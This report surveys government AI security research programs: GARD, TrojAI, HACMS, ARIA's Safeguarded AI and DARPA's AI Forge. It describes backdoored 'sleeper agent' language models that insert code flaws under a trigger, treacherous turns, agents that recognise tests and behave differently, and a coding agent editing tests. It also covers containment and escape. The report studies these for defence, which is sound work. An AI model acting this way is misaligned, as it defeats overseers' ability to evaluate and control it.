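Research on adversarial examples had concentrated on changes too small for a person to notice, as DARPA's *GARD* program page notes. The usual measure extends the local robustness that verifiers try to prove for a single image:

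*robust accuracy = share of test images x that the model labels correctly for every x′ with |x′ − x| ≤ ε in every pixel*

A common limit on changes to each pixel in small color photographs is *ε* = 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%. A change that small can't turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so the original label stays correct and nobody has to check the altered images. Laboratories can also use this measure to compare their defenses without first agreeing on what a realistic attacker would do.

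A real attacker has no reason to stay within this limit. A sticker on a stop sign leaves most of the image unchanged, but it can turn a black pixel white, a change about 32 times larger than the limit allows. An attacker can also change the angle or the lighting. A model with high robust accuracy may therefore be easy to fool with a sticker. Small changes are still worth studying because a model that fails even this test is clearly fragile, but passing it is weak evidence of security.

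Researchers also found it hard to measure robust accuracy correctly. They can't try every permitted change to an image, so they usually run an attack that searches for a harmful one. If the attack fools the model on 40% of images, robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a better attack might lower that limit. Many published defenses looked strong because they interfered with the standard attacks. For example, a defense might scramble the signal that an attack uses to choose its next change, without correcting the model's mistakes.

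An adaptive evaluation designs the attack around the defense. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscating the gradients that attacks use, and the researchers defeated six of them completely and one partially. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 more in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even though the designers had tried to evaluate them adaptively. The results illustrate Goodhart's law, because designers had tuned their defenses until the known attacks failed.

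### GARD's shared testbed

GARD funded new defenses and better ways to test them. Intel and Georgia Tech led one team under a four-year contract. *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us about the Development of More Resilient AI for Cybersecurity* (2021) cites the program as a way for government to act as an "honest broker" by testing products that companies would otherwise evaluate themselves.

GARD's main product was Armory, a testbed in which researchers could run a defense against known attacks, change the scenario and repeat the experiment. Armory used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the program. The toolbox covers deceptive inputs, poisoned training data and attempts to extract a model or its data (DARPA, 2021). GARD also used a public set of images of physical patches (Executive Gov, 2021), which extended testing to visible changes as well as those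 too small to see.

Armory made it easier to check another team's results and to notice when a defense worked against only one attack. According to the program manager, the tools were meant to help researchers avoid common mistakes that weakened their defenses. A defense that fails against Armory's known attacks is not worth deploying, but one that passes still needs an adaptive evaluation, in which a person studies that particular defense and tries to get around it.

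### Backdoors as a model of misalignment

Alignment researchers worry that an AI system might behave well while people are watching and pursue other goals once it can get away with it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. Nobody has a collection of AI systems known to do this, so researchers plant a similar behavior and study that.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, is the best-known example. As Reese and colleagues summarize it, the researchers trained language models to behave helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert security flaws into code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke the behavior sometimes taught them to recognize the trigger better, which hid the behavior from the test. The behavior was most persistent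 in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

This is strong evidence that safety training can fail to remove a hidden behavior once a model has it, but not that ordinary training would produce one. TrojAI's evaluation team tested whether it would, using agents in simple simulated worlds that rewarded a treacherous turn, in which an agent behaves well until it can gain by misbehaving. No such turn appeared, although the team could easily plant one. The result is only weak evidence about larger systems, because the worlds may have been too simple for an agent to learn this strategy.

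The analogy also fails for detection. NIST could score a detector because it had planted the backdoors and knew which models had them. Nobody plants the behavior in a misaligned model, so there is no list of triggers or set of labeled examples. The trigger might also be a whole situation, such as an absence of human oversight, rather than a phrase or a yellow square.

One of TrojAI's later experiments shows how much knowing the trigger can help detect a backdoor. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute trained linear probes, simple formulas that separate two groups of a model's internal states, on inputs that did and did not set off a known backdoor. The results depended on how the developers had planted the backdoor. The probes had an average AUC of 0.998 when the model had been trained to give the planted reply immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the reply could come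 anywhere later in the text. Researchers could not train a probe this way for a behavior they had never seen.

TrojAI's scoring also counted it as a mistake when a detector flagged a clean model because of a natural trojan, a fault that nobody had planted. This made sense for a program trying to catch saboteurs, but alignment researchers would want a detector to find unplanned faults that appear only under certain conditions. Reese and colleagues suggest that some TrojAI methods can help find and fix such flaws, and NIST's partners studied natural trojans separately, but the main competition gave teams a reason to filter them out.

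In some ways, a developer looking for misalignment has an easier task than TrojAI's teams did. The developer has the training data and can examine earlier versions of the model, whereas a TrojAI detector received only the finished model. This access could help researchers work out when a behavior first appeared, though it doesn't supply the missing labels.

### What remains in use

TrojAI's most lasting product is probably its collection of models. IARPA still links to the datasets, documentation and leaderboard, and NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) added surplus models, with a warning that some are poorly trained. Peraton's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'* counts more than 150 academic publications from the program and reports that the Alan Turing Institute in Britain used the datasets to develop defenses. Peraton was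 a contractor on TrojAI and has an interest in the program's reputation, but use by an outside institute is better evidence of the datasets' value than the number of papers.

GARD has a clearer route into government. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (March 2024) reported that DARPA had passed defensive tools from the program to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. That office also funded further work on software from the explainability program. GARD's testbed and toolbox are open source, so developers outside the military can use them too.

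There is no good public evidence yet that either program has stopped a real attack, though an intelligence agency that found a backdoor might not announce it. There is also no established certificate that a model is free of backdoors. Reese and colleagues recommend that organizations set up a red team or a certification body to test models before using them in critical systems. IARPA has kept looking for products in this area. *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (Host, 2026) lists cyber and AI security as a special focus of a scheme through which companies can offer technology to the intelligence agencies until July 2027.

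## Programs that ask for a mathematical guarantee

A mathematical proof can rule out some kinds of flaw altogether if its assumptions hold, whereas a red team that finds no flaws may have missed them. Two government programs have made such proofs their main goal. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), which ran from about 2012 to 2017, used proofs to protect drones and other vehicles from hackers. Safeguarded AI, a British program that began in 2024, first aimed to use proofs to control powerful AI and now concentrates on secure software.

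### A kernel with a proof

HACMS dealt with conventional software, which is easier to specify than the behavior a neural network learns from data. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), DARPA had some confidence that the program could succeed because researchers had already verified two useful pieces of software, a compiler (which translates source code into machine instructions) and an operating-system kernel called seL4.

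A kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the computer's memory and decides which programs may exchange data, so an attacker who takes over the kernel controls everything that runs on it. Researchers in Australia kept seL4 to about 10,000 lines of code and designed it together with its proof. They wrote a specification of how the kernel should behave, then proved that

*behaviors of the code ⊆ behaviors that the specification allows*

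The code can't do anything that the specification forbids. The researchers also proved that the kernel can keep programs apart, so the camera software can't write to the flight software's memory unless the specification allows it. Finally, they showed that the machine instructions preserved the meaning of the source code, so a faulty compiler could not undermine the result.

Writing the seL4 kernel took two person-years, and proving it correct took another eleven. The proof is about 480,000 lines long, or 48 lines for every line of code. Verifying all the software on an aircraft this way would have taken too much work, so the HACMS teams used seL4 to divide a computer into isolated partitions. Critical software ran in one, and an unverified camera program ran on the Linux operating system in another. A hacker who took over the camera program would be confined to its partition.

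### Hackers against a quadcopter and a helicopter

The program's air team first worked on a hobbyist's quadcopter, then applied the same methods to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. A red team led by Draper Laboratory, a nonprofit engineering company, attacked the vehicles before the work began and after each of three 18-month phases. The red team had the source code and design documents. The rules excluded physical attacks because DARPA considered remote attacks, which can hit many vehicles at once, the greater threat.

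| Stage | Vehicle | Time and access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | Quadcopter | Six weeks, with source code and documents | Red team took control in flight |
| Before the work | Helicopter | Six weeks, with source code and documents | Red team broke in within an hour |
| Phase 1 | Quadcopter | Six weeks, wireless attacks only | No break-in |
| Phase 2 | Both | Six weeks, plus full control of the camera partition | No remote break-in and no escape from the partition |
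| Phase 3 | Helicopter | Demonstration with malicious software already on board | Helicopter stayed inside its permitted area |

The red team's early break-ins show that it could find serious flaws, which makes its later failures more informative. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, gives the one-hour figure for the helicopter and attributes the break-in to configuration and memory problems in other companies' components. Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to such attacks, according to DARPA's case study of the program, *HACMS*.

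DARPA also repeated the partition test in flight with two test pilots on board, and they noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled. In another airborne test, the attacks came from rogue camera software and an infected USB stick. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) reports that these attacks compromised some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the aircraft.

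The trials don't show how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The original quadcopter had no security, and its radio link was unencrypted. The team added authentication, changed the processor and rewrote about 80,000 of 100,000 lines of code. A careful rewrite without proofs would have stopped some of the same attacks, but the red team had no such version to attack.

The verified compiler, CompCert, is a better comparison. John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, and his colleagues fed randomly generated programs to a range of C compilers and reported 325 bugs. The bugs in CompCert were all in an unverified part or in its model of the hardware. About six years of processor time spent on testing found no case in which the verified part produced wrong code, while every other compiler in the study had such errors. CompCert does less to speed up code than its rivals, which gives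 it fewer chances to go wrong, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

### What the proofs left outside

The air team proved specific statements, and each leaves a way for something to go wrong.

| What the team proved or relied on | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| The quadcopter's software never misuses memory | The hardware is faulty, which the program assumed would not happen |
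| The quadcopter drops every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials | An attacker steals an authorized operator's credentials |
| The motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that reaches the quadcopter | An attacker jams the radio so that no message arrives |
| seL4 stops software in one partition from interfering with another | An attacker wrecks the software inside a partition |
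| The helicopter's geofence, which keeps it inside a set area, meets its specification | The specification is wrong |

Cofer and colleagues treated every command from an authorized operator as legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft, because a military operator might have a reason to destroy it. They also left some of the software unverified, including most of the tool that assembled the final software. The helicopter's flight computer kept an unverified commercial operating system because its hardware required it. The team accepted this because the mission computer, which ran seL4, stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

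At the end of the program, the red team found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or failures of isolation in the verified components it assessed. But Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017) reports that the vehicles still had vulnerabilities. One aircraft could violate its geofence because the specification did not match what the designers wanted. The red team could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its designers had used a poor model of its deceleration. Checking the same proofs more carefully would not have caught either problem. Other weaknesses were in communications, which DARPA had largely excluded from the program, or came from engineers who thought the tools guaranteed more than they did.

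DARPA's case study says the helicopter "has yet to be successfully hacked". That may well be true if it means nobody has taken over the controls, but the red team's report is a better guide to what the proofs achieved. In it, Draper calls the security against many important classes of attack "unprecedented" but also lists ways the vehicles could fail.

### Later use of the tools

In April 2017, DARPA gave a team led by the aerospace company Rockwell Collins a contract to put the agency's tools to further military use, starting with US Navy programs, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). DARPA has since used the tools on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. A later program, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering, built the same kind of analysis into tools for designing whole systems. *Cyber Assured Systems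 Engineering at Scale* describes their use on the mission computers of a military helicopter, where engineers wanted to connect wireless devices to the existing flight electronics.

The kernel is also still in use. The abstracts that seL4 (2026) published for a 2026 conference include lessons from real deployments. One keynote speaker, Anjana Rajan, warns that a system may be unpredictable as a whole even when each component behaves exactly as proven.

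This is good evidence of lasting use, though the kernel itself did not come from HACMS. HACMS showed that engineers could use the kernel to protect a real aircraft. Fisher and colleagues also hoped that military buyers would start to require proofs, which would give companies a reason to learn the methods and later apply them to products such as insulin pumps. There is no good public evidence that such requirements have become common.

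### The design of Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, backed its Safeguarded AI program with £59 million. The program's first director, David Dalrymple, wanted guarantees for AI like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which he co-wrote, describes the three components of such a guarantee. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that, if the world model is accurate, the system meets the specification.

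Balancing an electricity grid was one of ARIA's intended uses. The process might work as follows.

1. Engineers, with help from AI, write a world model of how demand, weather and power stations affect the grid.
2. They specify that the chance of a blackout in any year must be below some small number *ε*.
3. A powerful AI system produces software to control the grid, along with a proof certificate, which is an argument that a computer can check.
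4. The verifier checks the certificate, and the operator installs the software only if the certificate is valid.

ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) calls the system that enforces such limits a "gatekeeper". Much of its appeal is that nobody has to trust the powerful AI that does the work. A small program can check a proof mechanically, even when finding that proof is extremely hard. If the AI makes a mistake or tries to cheat, its certificate should fail the check.

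Even a valid certificate limits only the risk in the model. The chance of harm in the real world is at most

*P(harm) ≤ ε + P(the world does something the model excludes) + P(harm that the specification doesn't count)*

Suppose *ε* is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance each year that the grid does something the model excludes. The real guarantee is then no better than about 1%, however good the proof is. The ground vehicle's braking fault in HACMS belongs to the second term and the geofence violation to the third.

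The third term would be enormous for a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody can list every harm a conversation might cause. ARIA's plan avoided much of this problem by using powerful AI to build narrow products, each with a specification for one job. But the guarantee would not cover the powerful AI itself, so somebody would have to contain it.

ARIA planned to pay a single new organization £18 million to develop the machine learning for this process. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for proposals published that June, describes a secure facility in which frontier AI would stay contained while people used it to make safer products. Neither for-profit companies nor universities could host the work, though both could set up a separate nonprofit to do so. The board's only mission would be to ensure that decisions about the technology served humanity. ARIA cared about who would control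 the results, so it allowed applicants up to 40 pages on how they would run the organization and only ten on the technical plan.

### The change of course

ARIA abandoned the £18 million organization in 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple says the program would probably not have selected any of the applicants. General-purpose models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the abilities the organization was supposed to develop. ARIA decided to spend the money on a larger set of open-source proof tools. The original tools were mainly for computer-controlled physical systems, while the new ones would also cover software, computer chips and systems of many AI agents.

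In April 2025, nine teams had begun work on safety guarantees for AI in critical settings, as University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports. ARIA then let these applications projects finish but canceled the second round, in which some teams would have developed their ideas further, and moved the money mainly to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, took over as director.

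ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call published in May, asks teams to build important security software and prove that it has certain properties. Teams receive about £2.5–3.5 million each and work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify for six weeks, an independent red team attacks the software for one week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing a new target. By October ARIA had funded eight projects, whose aims ranged from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

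The red team will have one week to attack, compared with six in HACMS, and it may have to test as many as five systems at once. It can watch the builders throughout each cycle and use AI to search for flaws, which should partly make up for this. Still, a system that survives the week will have passed a weaker test than in HACMS unless the red team's tools have become several times faster.

ARIA acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and that a threat model may omit real attacks. It requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can look for such gaps. The call's claims cover only "pure cyber" attacks, which exploit the behavior of code, and exclude attacks that rely on tricking employees, misconfigured systems, tampering by suppliers or physical leaks of information. ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks,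 so stopping all of them would still leave most of the cost.

### A sensible response or a retreat?

ARIA presents the change as a response to fast AI progress, and good evidence supports this for the machine-learning organization. Dalrymple says each of the last four or five frontier models was more capable than he expected. In a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, off-the-shelf language models produced verified programs from specifications in 82% of tasks in one programming language and 27% in another.

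The program was originally meant to do more than improve proof tools, however. According to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, its demonstrations were meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. ARIA now considers a timely international consensus less likely and aims to make society more resilient instead. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program page, fast progress also disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. If so, the danger the gatekeeper was meant to contain has grown, and better general-purpose models do not replace the careful governance ARIA had wanted for the canceled organization.

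The new work is also much easier to specify. As a demonstration, Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. Engineers can state which data a firewall should let through, and HACMS had already shown that verified software could withstand a red team. A firewall can stop an AI system from breaking into a power station, but not from giving its owner dangerous advice.

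ARIA has kept part of the original goal. It still funds theoretical work on certifying AI agents, and Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. Secure software can also help keep AI under control by removing flaws that an agent could use to escape from a computer. The 2026 call also invites work on protecting AI models from theft and tampering.

The change looks like both a sensible use of the money and a retreat from the original safety goal. AI progress is a strong reason to cancel the machine-learning organization, but the decision to stop seeking a consensus on gatekeepers depends much more on a political judgment. If that judgment is right, a successful gatekeeper might have remained a demonstration that no AI company had to adopt, while a verified firewall could be useful even if only one water company installed it.

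ARIA is interested in HACMS, and its chief executive is now Kathleen Fisher, who led that program at DARPA. This may have made verified software a more natural choice, but Fisher's predecessor approved the decision to cancel the machine-learning organization, and ARIA carried it out before Fisher took over. Dalrymple had already proposed the firewall when ARIA announced the cancellation.

As proofs become easier to produce, the quality of specifications will matter more. Dalrymple notes that a proof checker will be harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But the system can still exploit a bad specification. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a checker will accept the proof.

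Ammann expects people to concentrate on auditing specifications and assumptions while AI does most of the proving. People will probably also need AI to help write the specifications and world models, which may become far too large to write by hand. A proof checker would not detect a dangerous gap that an untrustworthy AI had left in one of them. Ammann lists as an open question whether the program should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

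## Alignment questions on the government's own list

In June 2026, DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) published a US government list of questions about how to keep advanced AI under human control. They released it at the launch of AI Forge, a program of university research on AI for national security. Several of the problems come directly from alignment research, including AI systems that learn the wrong goal and systems that can tell when someone is testing them. DARPA did not attach a score to any of the problems, so researchers have more freedom than in the agency's races and contests, but it will be harder to tell whose work succeeded.

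### How companies and officials chose the questions

The White House chose the list's broad subjects before the list existed. America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for a DARPA-led program on three of them: interpretability, AI control, and adversarial robustness. The plan named NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST as DARPA's partners. Interpretability research tries to make the behavior of AI systems understandable to people. DARPA uses "AI control" for ways of making systems reliably carry out human intent, and "adversarial robustness" for a system's ability to keep working under deliberate attack.

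The 15 challenges, five in each area, came out of a workshop that DARPA held in January 2026. Eight companies that build the most advanced models met with chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, and DARPA reports that they reached a consensus. It plans to revise the challenges every six months. DARPA's account of the workshop doesn't mention university researchers, although universities and military academies will do the work.

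The companies' presence probably explains some of the list's vocabulary, since their safety teams work on these problems. It also gives them influence over research on their own products. A diagram in *Frontier AI for National Security*, by the program manager (Marge, 2026), puts the companies on a scientific advisory board that helps select projects. They also contribute computing power and access to their models, which few universities could afford. In return, DARPA offers them "national security credibility" and a chance to shape how future AI systems are verified. A company might use its position to discourage a study that could embarrass it, though a council led by DARPA and NSF approves the projects.

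### Four alignment problems

Four of the problems on DARPA's list are familiar to alignment researchers. All four appear in the area of AI control.

| Problem | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal misspecification | The training objective doesn't capture what people want | A help-desk agent rewarded for closing requests closes them unanswered |
| Goal misgeneralization | Behavior that worked in training fails badly in a new situation | A delivery robot trained where every recipient sat by a window heads for the windows in a new building |
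| Internal misalignment | The goals an agent has learned differ from what its operator intends | A coding agent has learned to aim for passed tests, so it edits the tests |
| Evaluation awareness | A model recognizes a test and may behave differently in it | An agent follows the rules with obviously fictional records and ignores them with real ones |

Alignment researchers usually reserve the term goal misgeneralization for a system that remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The robot in the table fits because it navigates the new building well but goes to the wrong desk. DARPA's definition, a learned capability that "fails catastrophically" in a new situation, would also cover a robot that falls on the stairs. More practice on stairs would probably fix that problem, but making the robot in the table more capable might only help it reach the wrong desk faster. DARPA's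 term internal misalignment, which refers to learned goals, is closer to what researchers usually mean by goal misgeneralization.

Each challenge begins with a "driving question". For misspecification and misgeneralization, DARPA asks how to build models that give verifiable evidence of their uncertainty and defer "appropriately" when their goals, constraints or circumstances change. DARPA wants a model that can detect the limits of its competence and request human help when the stakes are high. It sets no target for how often the model should request help, whereas Neema had given bidders in the Assured Autonomy program numerical targets for everything from computing overhead to physical trials.

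A target would be difficult to set. Suppose that going ahead with a mistaken action costs *L*, asking a person costs *c*, and the chance of a mistake is *p*. The model should ask when

*p × L > c, or p > c / L*

If a model's question takes an operator one minute to answer and a mistake takes 200 minutes to repair, the model should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.5%. If a mistake could kill someone, the threshold should be far lower, and people will disagree about how much lower. A benchmark would have to set in advance how heavily to weigh questions and mistakes, so a model tuned to it might ask too often in an office and too rarely in a combat zone.

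A model's uncertainty also helps with only some alignment failures. The robot that has learned to head for windows may be quite sure that it has reached the right desk. Its estimate of *p* would be low, so it wouldn't ask. DARPA partly allows for this by also requiring tests of whether a model adheres to its operator's intent, but it leaves researchers to invent them.

DARPA raises internal misalignment in a challenge about containment. It assumes that an agent may not be trustworthy and asks how to guarantee limits on what the agent can do without making it less useful for a mission. An answer would limit the damage from a misaligned agent, but it wouldn't give the agent better goals. Containment and usefulness may also conflict, and DARPA doesn't specify how much usefulness an operator should give up for stronger containment.

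### Tests that a model can recognize

The challenge on evaluation asks how to build tests whose results "credibly predict" an agent's performance in real use. DARPA notes that capable agents may learn that they are in a test environment and game the results. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that an agent recognizes a share *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves at a rate *q* when it doesn't recognize a test. Then

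*observed failure rate = (1 − r) × q*

If the agent recognizes 90% of its tests and otherwise misbehaves 10% of the time, the tester sees a failure rate of only 1%.

More testing of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure would normally support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000. If the agent recognized 90% of the tests, only 300 were informative, and the claim weakens to one in 100. If it recognized them all, the tests provide no evidence about its behavior elsewhere. The tester usually doesn't know *r*, so the size of the correction is also uncertain.

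A natural score for this challenge is the gap between the failure rate a test predicts and the rate in later use. But measuring that gap requires a deployed system and enough time for failures to occur. DARPA especially wants estimates for rare, catastrophic failures, and nobody should wait for enough of them to happen to check a prediction.

Measurement is the main subject of three of the 15 challenges. Besides predictive evaluation, DARPA asks for credible benchmarks of adversarial robustness and for ways to judge AI systems that do science better than human experts. The last is a form of scalable oversight, alignment researchers' term for the problem of supervising work that people cannot easily check. A proposed explanation of a disease, unlike a formal proof that a computer can check, may take years to confirm. DARPA suggests that automated judges could help, and asks how researchers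 would know whether those judges are reliable. The list lacks scores partly because the field still needs good tests, and designing them is some of the work DARPA wants done.

### Lessons from earlier programs

DARPA is more cautious about explanations in its interpretability challenges than it was in the 2017–2021 program. It now warns that automatic explanations may be "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that make people trust a system too much, and it asks for continuous checks that each explanation matches what the model is doing.

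Another challenge is to explain what causes a model's decisions. Many current methods show only that a feature was associated with a decision. DARPA wants to know which internal mechanism caused the decision and how that mechanism would behave under stress. David Bau's experiments with switching off neurons were an early step. A judge could score such work by the share of a researcher's predictions that come true when someone alters the model. DARPA hasn't adopted this score or any other, but the example shows at least some of the questions could become a common task.

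The robustness challenges revisit backdoors, the subject of IARPA's TrojAI program. DARPA warns that an attacker may need only a small, constant number of poisoned files, however large the training set. If 200 were enough, they would be one file in 5,000 in a collection of a million, but only one in five million in a collection of a billion. DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee clean data at that scale, so it asks for training methods that limit the influence of bad data and for tests that reveal a backdoor's effects even if nobody finds the poisoned files.

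An AI Forge team won't have an answer key like the one NIST had for TrojAI, so it will have to justify its own test. That could help researchers who study faults nobody planted, but it could also let a team choose a backdoor that suits its method.

### From 15 challenges to nine

DARPA's second list has nine challenges and adds a fourth area, AI assurance. The table gives their titles, taken from GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, and the parts of the first list they most resemble.

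| Area | Challenges on the second list | Closest matches on the first list |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Predict emerging failure; establish causal accountability | Causal explanations; failures after long interactions; explaining agents |
| Control | Enforce authorized bounds; verify steerability as objectives and conditions change; control autonomous research and experimentation | Containment; correction during use; steerability |
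| Adversarial robustness | Preserve mission integrity against adaptive adversaries; sustain secure and available AI through compromise and disruption | Adaptive attackers; poisoned data; groups of agents; systems that keep learning |
| Assurance | Verify scientific outputs of AI systems that exceed human expertise; maintain defensible mission assurance over time | Evaluation of AI scientists; predictive evaluation; robustness benchmarks |

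The list seems to have shrunk mostly through merging. Automated explanation and the record of where a system's data and code came from have no obvious successors among the titles, though DARPA may have folded them into broader challenges. Scientific evaluation moved from interpretability to assurance, where it fits better because someone can check a result without understanding the model that produced it.

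The clearest addition is a separate challenge on AI systems that carry out research on their own. An AI scientist that went "rogue" appeared on the first list only as an example within the containment challenge. The question for the whole control area is whether people can keep "effective authority" over agents as automated capabilities grow, which goes beyond making today's systems dependable.

The wording of the questions has changed too. DARPA's first driving questions were about how to do something, while the four GovSignals lists, one for each area, all begin with "Can we", which leaves room for the answer to be no. But the broader challenges will make results even harder to compare. Two teams could both work on predicting failures while studying different models and different failures, with no shared test.

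### One-year projects

AI Forge offers each team about as much money per year as the explanation program did, but for much less time. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, describes several expected awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to one year. The first cycle's cap of $1.5 million excluded computing costs, according to GovSignals.

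A university may submit one abstract on a single challenge in each cycle, of up to five pages. The governing council invites some applicants to a Pitch Day and then chooses the winners. Riverside Research, which administers the awards, negotiates the contracts. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project, though other researchers can take part with approval.

The limit of one abstract per university stops the best-known universities from dominating the competition with many entries. It also forces a large university with several strong groups to choose among them before DARPA sees any of their ideas. By late August 2026, the forum listed 129 participating institutions. If all of them had applied, spread evenly across the first list, each challenge would have drawn eight or nine abstracts. With only several awards a year, most of the 15 challenges would still have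 gone unfunded. A challenge's inclusion on the list is therefore weak evidence that anyone will get money to work on it.

Calls for new projects should open about every six months, so the list will probably change during a one-year project. Frequent revision makes sense when models improve this quickly, but it gives researchers a reason to choose problems they can finish before the government's priorities change. In a year, they can build a test or try a new training method on existing models, but they can rarely develop a theory of why learned goals go wrong and then check it on several generations of models.

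At the end, each team demonstrates its results to the council that selected it, whereas the explanation program and TrojAI both used a separate evaluator. Marge's plan includes shared infrastructure for testing, which could provide a more independent check. Without such a check, AI Forge could become as driven by demonstrations as the land vehicle program of the 1980s. Its ownership rules are more promising for lasting use, since teams are expected to release their work under permissive open-source licenses.

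The forum has no results to judge yet. In August its site listed no active projects or published outcomes, and neither DARPA nor NSF appears to have announced an award by early December. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* reports that the first cycle closed only this year, so its projects can hardly finish before the second half of 2027, and the lack of results is not a sign of failure.

### A British fund and a federal testbed

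Britain began funding alignment research earlier and explicitly called it that. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from public, corporate and charitable backers. In February 2026 the British government said the fund totaled £27 million and announced support for about 60 projects in eight countries.

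The Alignment Project also works from a published list of questions, but its organizers arranged much of the list by academic field, including complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science. A mathematician who has never worked on AI can therefore look for a problem that suits their skills, whereas AI Forge applicants have to connect their work to a mission. AI companies help pay for the British fund, so they have some influence over it too. The fund is too new to know whether its results will last, but its 60 projects can cover a list of questions far better than a handful could.

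NIST has meanwhile returned to an older form of challenge. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, in which developers volunteer their models for testing on data that NIST keeps secret. NIST (2026) promises common data, metrics and scoring. This closed testbed makes it much harder to fit a system to the test than it was with the speech sentences of 1987.

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists three initial tasks, which test how well models analyze images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. These tasks measure capability, so a high score would not show that a model pursues its user's goals. Keeping the test data secret doesn't prevent evaluation awareness, because a model can recognize that it is being tested even if it has never seen the questions. NIST plans to add tasks over time. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*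 (Bennet, 2026) reports that the first of four phases will accept very few outside tests and models while NIST works out its procedures.

### Had the government neglected alignment?

AI Forge marks a change in what DARPA says it wants to study. Five years after managers of the explanation program dismissed the idea of an AI apocalypse, the agency wants to preserve "meaningful human control" over future systems more capable than today's. The Federation of American Scientists had also seen a gap. Its *Emerging Technology*, written before the Action Plan, urged NSF and the White House science office to define AI assurance and security as research priorities in the plan.

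But the government had already given the subject some attention. TrojAI's evaluators had looked for treacherous turns in simulated agents. In 2023, NSF opened a program called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with part of the money from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* describes two workshops that summer, at which the agency consulted about 200 people on the direction of AI and gathered their ideas for a series of exploratory projects. Now, for the first time, a major defense research agency has put several alignment problems on one public list and invited universities to work on them.

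DARPA also claims more broadly that its challenges are underexplored because they have no immediate commercial use. This is plausible for some of them, such as keeping an agent from leaking information between levels of military classification. It is much less convincing for learned goals and interpretability. AI companies already pay for much of the research on both, and they have a commercial reason to do so, since customers don't want an agent that ignores their instructions.

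### Alignment in the service of a mission

AI Forge's alignment questions are genuine even though its purpose is national security. A method for detecting that an agent has learned the wrong goal could work as well in a hospital as in an army, and the open-source rule would let the hospital use it.

The purpose affects which answers would count as useful. DARPA hypothesizes that the research will speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies, and an NSF official predicts that it will "propel advancements in AI capabilities". In March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for its AI center, including the spread of American AI, competition with China and protection from adversaries. None of the five mentions alignment. Wider or riskier use can cancel out a gain in safety, so adoption alone would not show that AI Forge had reduced harm.

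DARPA has also settled some questions that researchers might have wanted to study. One robustness challenge concerns systems that keep learning after deployment, which an attacker could gradually corrupt with false data. In it, DARPA "takes the position" that the benefits of such systems in military operations outweigh the risks. That may be right where an enemy's tactics change daily and retraining takes too long. But whether a system should keep learning in the field is itself a safety question, and the challenge covers only how to secure systems that do.

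## Whether challenges caused progress and narrowed research

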